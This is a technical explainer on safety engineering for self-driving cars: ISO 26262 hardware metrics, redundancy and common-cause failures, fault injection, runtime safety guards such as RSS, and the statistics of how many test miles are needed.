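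Silent wrong results are the hardest failures to deal with. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults, such as those from wear, in individual logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They ran 63 small test programs, using over three million hours of simulator time. Nearly half of the faults that affected the outcome gave no warning. About 25,000 cases ended in silently wrong output, while 28,000 ended in a detected error or a frozen program.

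Software can check for impossible values such as infinity, but these made up only 1% of the corrupted values. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, which a driving program could easily treat as real data. The simulation doesn't show how often such faults occur on the road, and a car's chip may behave differently.

### ISO 26262's three hardware measures

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. ISO 26262 defines three metrics for judging whether a design controls random hardware failures well enough.

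The single-point fault metric (SPFM) covers faults that can violate a safety goal by themselves. Some have no safety mechanism to catch them, and others are the remainder that a mechanism misses, known as residual faults. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety cases, gives the formula as

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

where λ is a failure rate, SPF stands for single-point faults, RF for residual faults, and the sums cover all safety-related hardware.

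The latent fault metric (LFM) covers faults that do no harm until something else breaks. A backup power supply might fail in March without anyone noticing, and the car loses all power when the main supply fails in June. Safety mechanisms can fail in this way too, as *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* points out. The formula is

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / (Σλ − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF))

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate at which these failures violate a safety goal. According to Infineon, a chip maker, it is one of two methods the standard allows for this part of the analysis.

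| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The PMHF targets also appear in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, and the LFM targets in *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of unsigned engineering notes.

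A design has to meet both the percentages and the absolute rate, because a chip with ten times as much circuitry as another can have the same SPFM and still fail dangerously ten times as often.

### A failure budget

Suppose a driving computer has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults, or one per million hours. If its safety mechanisms catch 99% of them, the remaining 10 FIT, or one failure per 100 million hours, is at the ASIL D limit.

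A fleet of 3,800 cars that each drive 10 hours a day totals about 14 million driving hours a year. Without the mechanisms, the fleet would have about 14 dangerous computer failures a year. With the mechanisms catching 99% of these faults, it would have about one every seven years. They would catch about 14 faults a year, and a car would have to stop safely after each one. If they caught 98% instead, the rate of dangerous failures would double.

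The computer can't use the whole 10 FIT, because the target applies to everything that could violate the safety goal, including sensors, wiring and actuators. *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives an example in which a control unit gets 3 FIT and the other hardware shares the rest. With 3 FIT, our computer would have to catch 99.7% of its dangerous faults.

The European Commission's indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours equals 100 FIT. Ten safety goals at 10 FIT each would reach that rate if every violation killed someone. Most violations wouldn't, but the 100 FIT also has to cover deaths from perception and planning errors.

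These budgets are much less certain than they look, because nobody can confirm a rate of 10 FIT by driving before a car goes on sale. Engineers estimate it from handbooks, radiation tests and assumptions about use. A private car driven for an hour a day accumulates about 5,500 hours in 15 years, which a robotaxi can reach in 18 months. *On the Application of ISO 26262* warns that many of the standard's detailed analyses become very burdensome or even impossible for computers as powerful as those in self-driving vehicles. A budget is still useful for finding the weakest part of a design.

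### Catching faults while the car is driving

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits. Seven of them each record whether a different selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the memory flips it back. The eighth covers the whole group and reveals when two bits have flipped. The memory can't correct a double flip, so the computer has to reload the data or hand over to a backup.

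Lockstep processors detect calculation errors by running the same instructions on two cores while a separate circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the pair usually has to stop or restart. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial core with lockstep and error-correcting memory that received ASIL D certification in 2025. Lockstep adds little hardware to a small control processor but a lot to a large GPU. Tung and colleagues note that detecting silent errors by duplication takes twice the computing, and correcting them takes three times as much.

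A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a handover. A watchdog won't detect wrong outputs if the software still resets the timer on time.

All of these mechanisms need electricity, so the main and backup computers need separate power supplies, each with its own fuses and wiring. They also need switches that isolate a short circuit before it lowers the voltage in both supplies.

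### Why a driverless car must be fail-operational

A driverless car has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can still steer, brake and sense its surroundings after a fault, at least until it has stopped safely. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first Level 3 system. It explains that the driver is a much weaker fallback from Level 3 upwards, so every component that detects danger or responds to it has to meet far higher demands.

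The usual solution is two channels, each able to stop the car. Suppose each fails once per million hours, and the car needs one minute to stop after losing a channel. Either channel can fail first, so the rate at which both fail by chance is

2 × 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × 1/60) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour

This is so small that it hardly matters, but it depends on two assumptions.

This estimate assumes that the car detects the first failure immediately. If the backup can fail silently and the car tests it only every 1,000 hours, a broken backup goes undetected for 500 hours on average. The rate of losing both channels is then about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × 500) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 15,000 times higher than with immediate detection. This is why ISO 26262 has a separate metric for latent faults.

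The other is that the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both, such as a coolant leak, water in a shared connector or the same software bug. If just 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause, both channels fail together at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

That rate is 300,000 times the rate from chance alone and uses up the whole ASIL D budget. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the rate only tenfold, and adding a third identical channel might not reduce it at all.

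The 1% is also the hardest number to establish. Engineers estimate it by looking for everything the channels share, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) shows that ISO 26262 has a clause on analysing dependent failures. But an analyst can miss a shared part, and a test would take around 100 million hours to produce one joint failure.

The same problem affects redundant sensors. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the combined system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor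 of 100.

If heavy spray makes two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true miss rate is about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues assume that sensors fail independently only for a first analysis, and they justify this by the use of three different sensor types: a camera, a lidar and a radar.

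Using different technologies, designs or suppliers reduces the risk of common-cause failure, as *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) explains. But the industry is partly moving the other way. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review article, describes a major trend towards running many functions on shared computers and separating them only in software. This saves money and wiring, but the software that separates the functions has to be extremely dependable, and it can't keep them working if the chip they share fails.

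### What fault-injection experiments show

Engineers also use fault injection on neural networks, to find out how often a flipped bit changes what the car does.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a chip that runs neural networks. They flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment and compared the result with a fault-free run. The most vulnerable registers were the 32-bit ones that add up partial results. A fault there changed the classification up to 25% of the time in a simple network for reading handwritten digits, but only about 2.5% of the time in a better-designed network for the same task. When a nearly identical network classified small colour photographs, the figure rose to 30%. Jonckers and colleagues think this is probably because it was less accurate (70.8% against 98.6%), which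 left less margin for error. These networks are much smaller than those in a car.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested the neural network in openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system. Their main experiment consisted of 400 simulated drives, in which they flipped two bits in the network's stored settings. They compared random flips with flips that they had selected to do the most damage:

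| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Most damaging | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Most damaging | Most dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random bit flips were almost harmless, which is reassuring about cosmic radiation because it flips bits at random. But an attacker who can alter memory could choose the worst bits. Random testing would be unlikely to find those bits, since a production system can have more than 53 billion possible pairs.

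Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can't correct them. That limit applies only when both bits are in the same group, and even then the memory can detect the error. It corrects both flips when the bits are in different groups. A car with such memory, and software that responds to its warnings, should therefore do much better than the table suggests.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected real embedded computers to a driving simulator. When the share of dropped camera frames rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate for overtaking fell from 97% to 55%, while the rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94%. They also injected bit flips into the processors' registers, which did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception.

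The faults here differ from those in the openpilot results, which may explain the apparent conflict. A flipped bit in a register may spoil one frame, and the next frame can correct the error, whereas a flipped bit in the network's stored settings affects every frame until the computer reloads them. A car could therefore use lockstep for its control software and regularly check the network's settings against a protected copy.

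Fault injection, too, can miss some hardware failures. Many software tools flip one bit at a time, but Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip errors on the GPU they studied. A survey cited in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) found that software-level injection can't reproduce some failures in how a chip executes a program.

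Random hardware faults deserve the effort spent on them, even though perception and planning probably cause more crashes today and no hardware failed in the Tempe or San Francisco crashes. Hardware failures are rare partly because engineers put so much work into preventing them, and neglecting them would do more harm as the fleet grows. One bad batch of power converters could disable hundreds of cars in the same month.

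### How the ODD sets the computer's requirements

A car travelling at 105 km/h covers 2.9 metres in a tenth of a second, compared with 1.1 metres at 40 km/h. A freeway ODD therefore needs a faster computer, and the slowest response matters more than the average. Suppose the software normally takes 0.1 seconds per frame but takes 0.5 seconds for one frame in a thousand. At ten frames a second, a slow frame occurs about every 100 seconds, and at freeway speed the car travels nearly 12 metres further before it responds. If this delayed braking on a wet road, a car that would otherwise have had just enough room to stop would hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

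The ODD also determines how long the backup has to work. Braking from 105 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 7 seconds, but driving 3 kilometres to the next exit at 80 km/h takes more than two minutes. If the backup computer, sensors, steering and brakes draw 1.5 kilowatts (an invented figure), stopping in the lane uses about 3 watt-hours and reaching the exit uses about 56. The chance of a second independent failure is tiny in both cases, so the longer trip mainly requires more battery capacity and better backup sensing.

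Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, present a formal design method that starts with what the car must do after each fault. They then work out which hardware that requires in the operational design domain (ODD), and only then compare costs. In a Level 4 example with invented parameters, removing parts alone offered little scope for savings, but moving and merging functions offered more. The best design in the example cut lifetime cost by 5.55%. Merging functions can also create common causes of failure, which the method leaves to a separate model.

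Temperature and road conditions determine the environmental tests. AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for chips, grades them by temperature range, and grade 2 covers −40 to 105°C. ISO 16750 covers complete electronic units and includes tests for vibration, shock, temperature changes, moisture, salt and dips in supply voltage. When Waymo introduced its fifth-generation hardware in 2020, it said it had tested the equipment for storms, salted roads, extreme heat and dirt storms, but it did not publish the test limits or results.

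Such tests are good at finding weak designs but can't demonstrate very low failure rates. If a maker runs 231 chips for 1,000 hours at a temperature that ages them eight times as fast, and none fails, the test is equivalent to about 1.8 million hours of normal use. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above roughly 1,600 FIT, which is 160 times the ASIL D limit.

### NVIDIA's Thor and the limits of its certification

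NVIDIA sells a chip called Thor for both robots and cars. The company says the car version can perform up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about four times as many as its predecessor, Orin.

In a February 2026 brief on the robotics version, NVIDIA describes several layers of protection. One part of the chip, the "safety island", monitors the rest using its own processors, memory, power rail and clocks. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board monitors the chip. The system also has error-correcting memory, built-in tests, monitors for temperature, voltage and clock speed, and a regular "heartbeat" signal that shows it is still running. The car version uses a different board, so the monitoring from outside the chip may differ.

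NVIDIA says its development process for the chip complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D. This rating covers design mistakes, and the chip meets only ASIL B for random hardware failures. The forum post *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262* reports the same split rating for Orin. NVIDIA's claim that the car version supports "up to ISO 26262 ASIL-D use cases" can still be true if the carmaker adds a second channel.

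A carmaker might use two such computers, each with 100 FIT of dangerous failures. If 1% of these failures have a common cause, those common-cause failures take up 1 FIT of the 10 FIT budget, and if 10% do, they take up all of it. The result depends on the carmaker's cooling, wiring and power supplies, which NVIDIA does not control.

Assessors evaluated the Orin chip as a "safety element out of context", meaning apart from any particular vehicle. The carmaker has to show that their assumptions hold in its car, for example that something responds to the chip's error signals in time. The operating system needs its own certification, and each version is assessed separately. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that version 5.2 of NVIDIA's system met ASIL B. NVIDIA later announced that version 6.0 conformed to ASIL D, with final certification still pending. None of these assessments covers whether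 the carmaker's neural network detects pedestrians.

### What a new chip or a large update does to earlier evidence

Replacing a chip or updating the software makes some of the earlier evidence out of date:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New chip, same software | Failure rates, fault injection, response times, environmental tests | Hazard analysis, and driving tests if the outputs match |
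| Retrained network, same chip | Detection tests, fault injection, response times | Chip failure rates, vibration and power tests |
| Large software update, same chip | Driving tests, response times, separation between programs, heat | Vibration and power tests |

The same network can give slightly different results on a new chip, because the chip may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The detector could then miss a pedestrian it only just recognised on the old chip. The network may also respond differently to faults. *BitIR* (2026), which presents a method for injecting equivalent faults on GPUs from different makers, calls it an open question whether the same fault has the same outcome on each.

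A software update can also change how well the car tolerates hardware faults. In experiments by Jonckers and colleagues, the same simulated chip was about ten times as likely to misclassify an image after a fault when it ran a less accurate network. An update can affect the hardware's lifetime too. If a larger network keeps the chip at 65°C instead of 55°C, the Arrhenius equation implies that the chip ages about twice as fast.

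Andreasyan and colleagues write that each over-the-air update can require work including renewed validation, checks for new errors and requalification of the compiler, which translates the source code for the chip. Yuan and Kurdahi used a language model to write fault tests, and estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. But running 1,000 tests still takes 200 hours, or more than eight days on one test rig. A company that updates its cars every week would need several rigs or have to justify skipping the tests that it believes the update can't affect.

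## Independent safety checks and their dependence on perception

Some engineers propose leaving the learned driving software as it is and adding a guard, a small separate component that checks each command against explicit safety rules and overrides the unsafe ones. Engineers call this runtime verification because the checks happen while the car is operating. As long as the guard responds correctly in the situations the car actually meets, nobody has to prove that the driving software is safe in every possible situation. A company that updates its driving software every week would also have far less to retest if safety didn't depend on that software.

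### Guards with and without machine learning

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) divides guarded systems into two classes. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning. The report's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Engineers can assure both systems to a very high level, so the aircraft's safety hardly depends on how well the learned software flies it.

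In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself needs machine learning, usually for perception. A car in traffic is the main example. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that its guard needs. The domain model describes how things move, brake and turn, and people can write it down as physics and verify it. The local model records where nearby road users, signs and lanes currently are. It normally comes from learned perception, which is the part of the system that most needs guarding.

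Designers can sometimes move a vehicle into the first class by changing its task. A shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need sophisticated perception, but it can't serve ordinary streets.

### A provable following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for a driving guard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others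 from hitting it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

where v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ the leader's speed, ρ the follower's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can count on, and B the hardest braking it expects from the leader. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first three terms are the follower's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the distance the leader covers while it stops.

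Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, might be accelerating at 0.3 g and can brake at 0.6 g, while the leader can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The gap must be at least

12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

The proof is by induction. While the gap is at least d, the follower may drive normally. Once the gap falls below d, the follower must brake at b or harder after its response time, and d is long enough for that to prevent a collision. When the gap is safe again, the same argument starts over. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the result as a mathematical theorem that following the rules avoids collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

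The theorem holds only if the leader brakes no harder than B. If the leader brakes harder, perhaps because a boulder falls in front of it, the follower may hit it. Setting B to infinity would remove that risk, but the car would have to treat every leader as stationary and keep 72 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, since they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about other people.

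The original proof also assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the opposite case. If the leader in the example can brake at only 0.3 g, the formula allows any gap, because the follower stops in a shorter distance. But the follower could still hit the leader before both have stopped. Their corrected formula requires a gap of 2.2 metres.

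### Right rule, wrong positions

RSS takes the leader's position and speed as given. Suppose the true gap in the example is 35 metres but perception reports 45. The guard approves the gap, and if the leader brakes fully, the car may hit it. If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and perception reports 25, the guard still requires 40.5 metres when the safe gap is 52. If perception misses the leader completely, the guard has no values to put into the formula and won't brake. The theorem is still correct in all three cases, but the guard is applying it to a wrong description of the road.

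*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of perception. The test car drove safely in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect information from the simulator, but it collided or left its lane in 45 of them when it used learned perception. Adding a module that corrects perception while the car drives made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the bounds that the researchers had derived from data, which broke an assumption behind the module's guarantee.

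### Emergency braking as a guard

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar safety check that can work without machine learning. A conventional version can brake for a solid object ahead without identifying it. Some production versions do use learned perception, which puts them in the second class. Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking in the Volvo that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

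However, emergency braking protects against only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. They also cite an NHTSA study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which involve forward collisions. A forward-looking guard would probably not have stopped the Cruise car from pulling away with a woman underneath it.

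An independent safety check also needs sensors with enough range. The robot that Expósito Jiménez and colleagues analysed triggers its emergency brake at the RSS distance for a stationary obstacle. This works only if its sensors can detect the obstacle from beyond that distance.

False alarms limit how sensitive the guard can be. If it brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 3,800 cars driving 10 hours a day will make 38 needless emergency stops a day, some of them with another car close behind. The driving software also has to allow for the guard, and may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because the guard would brake hard in response.

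Many circumstances can lead to a crash, but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, mainly braking and swerving. A small set of guards might therefore be enough, even if no one lists all the causes. The guards must still detect the danger and choose the right response, and swerving requires knowing whether the next lane is clear.

### Two guards tested in 2026

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tests the limits of a safety check that doesn't use learned perception. It starts from the design in *Perception Simplex* (2022), in which a program groups lidar points by their geometry. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + m, where k and m depend on the lidar and the program. The minimum height for guaranteed detection therefore increases with distance, and this limit determines the highest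 speed at which the car can always stop.

The drawback is that the guard can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for one beside the car's path. Bansal and colleagues let their guard use the learned driver's lane detection. It then brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and merely releases the throttle for those in the next lane. They made the learned driver ignore a parked obstacle and ran each simulated case 10 times:

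| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 collisions | 10 completed routes |
| Guard without lane detection | No collisions, 10 stops | No collisions, 1 completed route |
| Guard with lane detection | No collisions, 10 stops | No collisions, 7 completed routes |

In a separate simulator, the guard also sent the planning software the obstacle's location so that the car could steer around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

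These results show that a simple guard is useful but causes unnecessary stops. But the tests took place in clear daylight with no traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

Using lane detection also adds a risk, because it relies on the same sensor data as obstacle detection, and glare or fog could spoil both at once. The guard might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake for it. Bansal and colleagues treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. They acknowledge that their design is riskier than the older one when both functions fail, and they exclude that case from the guarantee.

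*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety guard that relies on learned perception. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. For several of these rules, it calculates the highest speed from which the car can stop within the available distance. When the learned driving model's command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies all five. In simulated tests of rare situations, this raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, without retraining.

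The guard relies mostly on the learned driver's own outputs, including its detected objects and planned path. It can therefore correct a driver that detects a red light and fails to stop, but not one that fails to detect the light. For obstacles, the guard also brakes when there is a solid radar echo on the planned path, whether or not the driver has recognised the object. The large drop in collisions suggests that learned drivers often fail to act on information they already have, and that a guard can fix this fairly easily.

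### Micro-ODDs

Even with perfect positions, a guard needs to know how well the car can brake. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 90 km/h for different braking abilities:

| Leader's hardest braking | Follower can brake at 0.6 g | Follower can brake at 0.3 g | Follower can brake at 0.05 g (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 9 m | 68 m | 664 m |
| 1 g | 41 m | 100 m | 695 m |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay almost 700 metres behind the car ahead, even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues instead divide the ODD into many micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on conditions such as grip and slope, so that engineers can prove a safe distance for each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD.

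The car can also switch micro-ODDs before conditions change. It might select one for icy roads before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, or one with a very low speed limit when a ball rolls into the street. A developer could start with a cautious limit of 20 km/h in most conditions and raise it for each micro-ODD as evidence accumulates.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each micro-ODD its own guard. In dense traffic, this might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it could be a camera with conventional software that looks further ahead and reduces speed. A separate detector would select the guard, and they think this selection may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

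That is plausible for road type, which the car can look up on a map, but much less plausible for grip. If a detector mistook ice for dry asphalt, the car would select a gap of 41 metres when it needs 695.

### Do different systems fail together?

If no single perception system is good enough, a car could use two different ones, such as a learned driver and a guard with its own sensors and training data. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million.

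The multiplication is correct, but the assumption of independence is doubtful because some scenes are hard for every system. As an invented example, suppose 1% of scenes are hard, such as those with a dark-clothed pedestrian in heavy spray. Each system fails in 9 of every 1,000 hard scenes and 1 of every 100,000 others, or about 1 in 10,000 overall. Even if the systems fail independently within each kind of scene, they will fail together in about 1 in 1.2 million scenes, roughly 80 times the rate obtained by simple multiplication.

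Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence. They propose three perception systems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger at a rate of at most p per hour, and raises a false alarm at a rate of at most p, the combined error rate is at most

6cp²

where c is how many times more often two systems fail together than chance would predict. With c = 1, a target of one error per billion hours requires a p of about 1 in 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each system for around 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole for a billion.

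Nobody can measure c by driving, because at those rates any given pair of systems would fail together about once in 6 billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, although tests can give modest confidence that they are and can reveal signs that they are not.

Without measurements, the case for a low c has to rest on physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras and lidars make different mistakes in bad weather, because cameras miss objects while lidars report objects that aren't there. This is partly true, but in fog-chamber tests by Bijelic and colleagues, thick fog also made lidars miss a real target.

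Separate sensors can also share a cause of failure in the software that processes their data. Possenti and colleagues point out that software faults can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that the errors of neural networks may not be independent even when the networks use different data sources, though the experiments didn't compare cameras, lidar and radar.

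### What diversity is worth without a number

Two different systems together are still generally more reliable than one. In the example with hard scenes, they fail about 120 times less often than either one alone. The true factor could be 10 or 1,000, and a developer who can't measure it shouldn't claim a particular figure.

A second system also lets the car check for disagreements. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor requires a majority of separate learned perception systems to confirm each object in a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed and braking distance. A serious inconsistency between the systems raises a safety flag, but the monitor raises no flag if they all miss the same pedestrian.

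Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to use diversity in a way that requires less of it. Nuclear power stations usually have three layers: a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system. Operators don't need to know exactly how reliable the middle layer is, because it is there to make shutdowns rarer.

A car could have a learned driver, a separate learned system used only for safety, and conventional emergency braking. For example, the learned driver might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. Emergency braking would treat the object as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The learned safety system would also treat it as an obstacle, but would detect it earlier and could change lanes before emergency braking was needed.

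This claim is much easier to test than independence. If the middle system cuts emergency stops from one every 100 hours to one every 1,000, a small fleet can confirm it within weeks. The final guarantee then depends on the emergency brake, so it doesn't cover anything the brake fails to detect.

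## How much evidence is enough: test miles, safety cases and crash records

Deaths are far rarer than emergency stops. Human drivers in the United States cover more than 90 million miles per death, so a test fleet could go years without one even if its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

### Test miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of R per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−RN). For a test to be convincing, a car with a death rate of R or worse should have only a small chance, 1 − C, of passing by luck. That requires

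N = −ln(1 − C)/R

miles without a death. The research organisation RAND made this calculation in 2016 with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the answer is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years, and by then the company would have replaced their software many times.

The distance depends heavily on the claim:

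| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles without such an event |
|---|---|
| Reported injuries no more frequent than with human drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million |
| Deaths no more frequent than with human drivers | 275 million |
| Deaths 10 times rarer | 2.7 billion |
| Deaths 100 times rarer | 27 billion |

The last row is plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's current road deaths, would be a disaster.

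Here, "95% confidence" means that a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. It doesn't mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safer than a human driver, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the car before the test.

### What earlier confidence adds

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failure if all we know is that it has already run n hours without one. One way to get this result is to start by assuming that every failure rate is equally plausible. The chance of m more hours without failure is then n/(n + m), which is 50% for another n hours and about 9% for another 10n.

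Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft systems for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a rate that would take about 115,000 years to test on a single copy. They can do this because engineers first examine the design and its construction until they have good reason to believe it has no serious faults. If they are 95% confident of that, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more without one.

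The method behind this prediction, Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), assumes the worst about whatever the engineers don't know. Here, they allow a 5% chance that the system has a fault, but don't know how often that fault would cause failures. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up during the test, and one that causes extremely rare failures would hardly matter in the next 10n hours. The worst case lies between these extremes, and even then the chance of 10n more hours without a failure is at least 96%. If the engineers are only 50% confident that the system has no fault, this minimum falls to 60%.

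Most of that 96% comes from the design review, since even before any testing, 95% confidence that the design is fault-free implies at least a 95% chance of no failures. Engineers can't have that confidence in learned driving software, or in a guard that relies on learned perception.

A weaker prior belief can also help. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied CBI to RAND's question. Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. They start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, each million miles without a death raises the odds by about 1.1%, so 69 million miles are enough. If they start with only 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and they need 476 million miles, well above RAND's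 figure.

Prior confidence can therefore replace 200 million miles of driving, but only if the assessors have good grounds for it. Otherwise, a developer who claims 90% prior confidence is assuming most of what the evidence is supposed to show.

### Bootstrapping

With bootstrapping, a manufacturer starts with a few copies of a system and uses their record to justify the next stage, so it doesn't need evidence for the whole service life on the first day. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, all copies together will eventually run for a billion hours, but only 100,000 of those fall in the first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. A successful first year then supports more hours of operation, with more copies, in the second.

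Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Without prior confidence, a company that expands its driving tenfold after a clean year has only a 9% chance of another clean period, which supports his objection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the method if there is justified confidence in the design, but points out that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They reply that the method is ethical because the risk is acceptable at every stage and later experience only reduces the estimate.

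That reply works if the starting risk is acceptable to everyone exposed to it. A pedestrian crossing in front of an early robotaxi hasn't chosen that risk as its passengers have, which is a reason to set the initial standard by the risk to pedestrians.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the future resembles the past, and a software update can break that assumption. But updates can also fix faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect.

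### A safety case for driving in rain

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the broad one.

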